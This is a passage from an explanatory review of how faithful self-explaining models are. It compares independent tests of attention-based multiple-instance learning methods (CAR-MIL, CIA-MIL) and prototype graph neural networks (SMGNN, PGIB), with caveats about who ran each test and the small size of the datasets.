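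The rule sometimes improved accuracy on unfamiliar graphs. For the version based on SMGNN, accuracy rose from 85% to 100% on one altered set of red and blue graphs but fell from 62% to 43% on one altered set of motif graphs.

### Tests by other researchers

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them, but some researchers have tested each other's work. The developers of CAR-MIL also tested CIA-MIL, an earlier method that compares learned attention with random attention during training. When they removed patches in order of importance, CIA-MIL's confidence fell in much the same way as CAR-MIL's. This is useful support for training attention through interventions because it comes from researchers with a competing method. In classification, CIA-MIL did better than ordinary attention pooling at predicting TP53 mutations (AUC 77.5 against 74.0) and slightly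 better at detecting metastases, but worse on the other three datasets.

*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* gives a less favourable result for two GNNs that learn typical subgraphs, or prototypes, for each class. The researchers ranked the prototypes by how differently they affected the classes, then compared removing the top-ranked ones with keeping only those. For the model PGIB on the MUTAG molecules, removing the lower-ranked half reduced the probability of the correct class by about 22 percentage points more than removing the top half did, so the ranking had placed the more influential half at the bottom.

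This doesn't contradict the results reported by PGIB's developers, who had evaluated explanations of single graphs, not of whole classes. The researchers who ran the test chose the ranking rule and were promoting their own model. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, which left about 19 for testing in each run.
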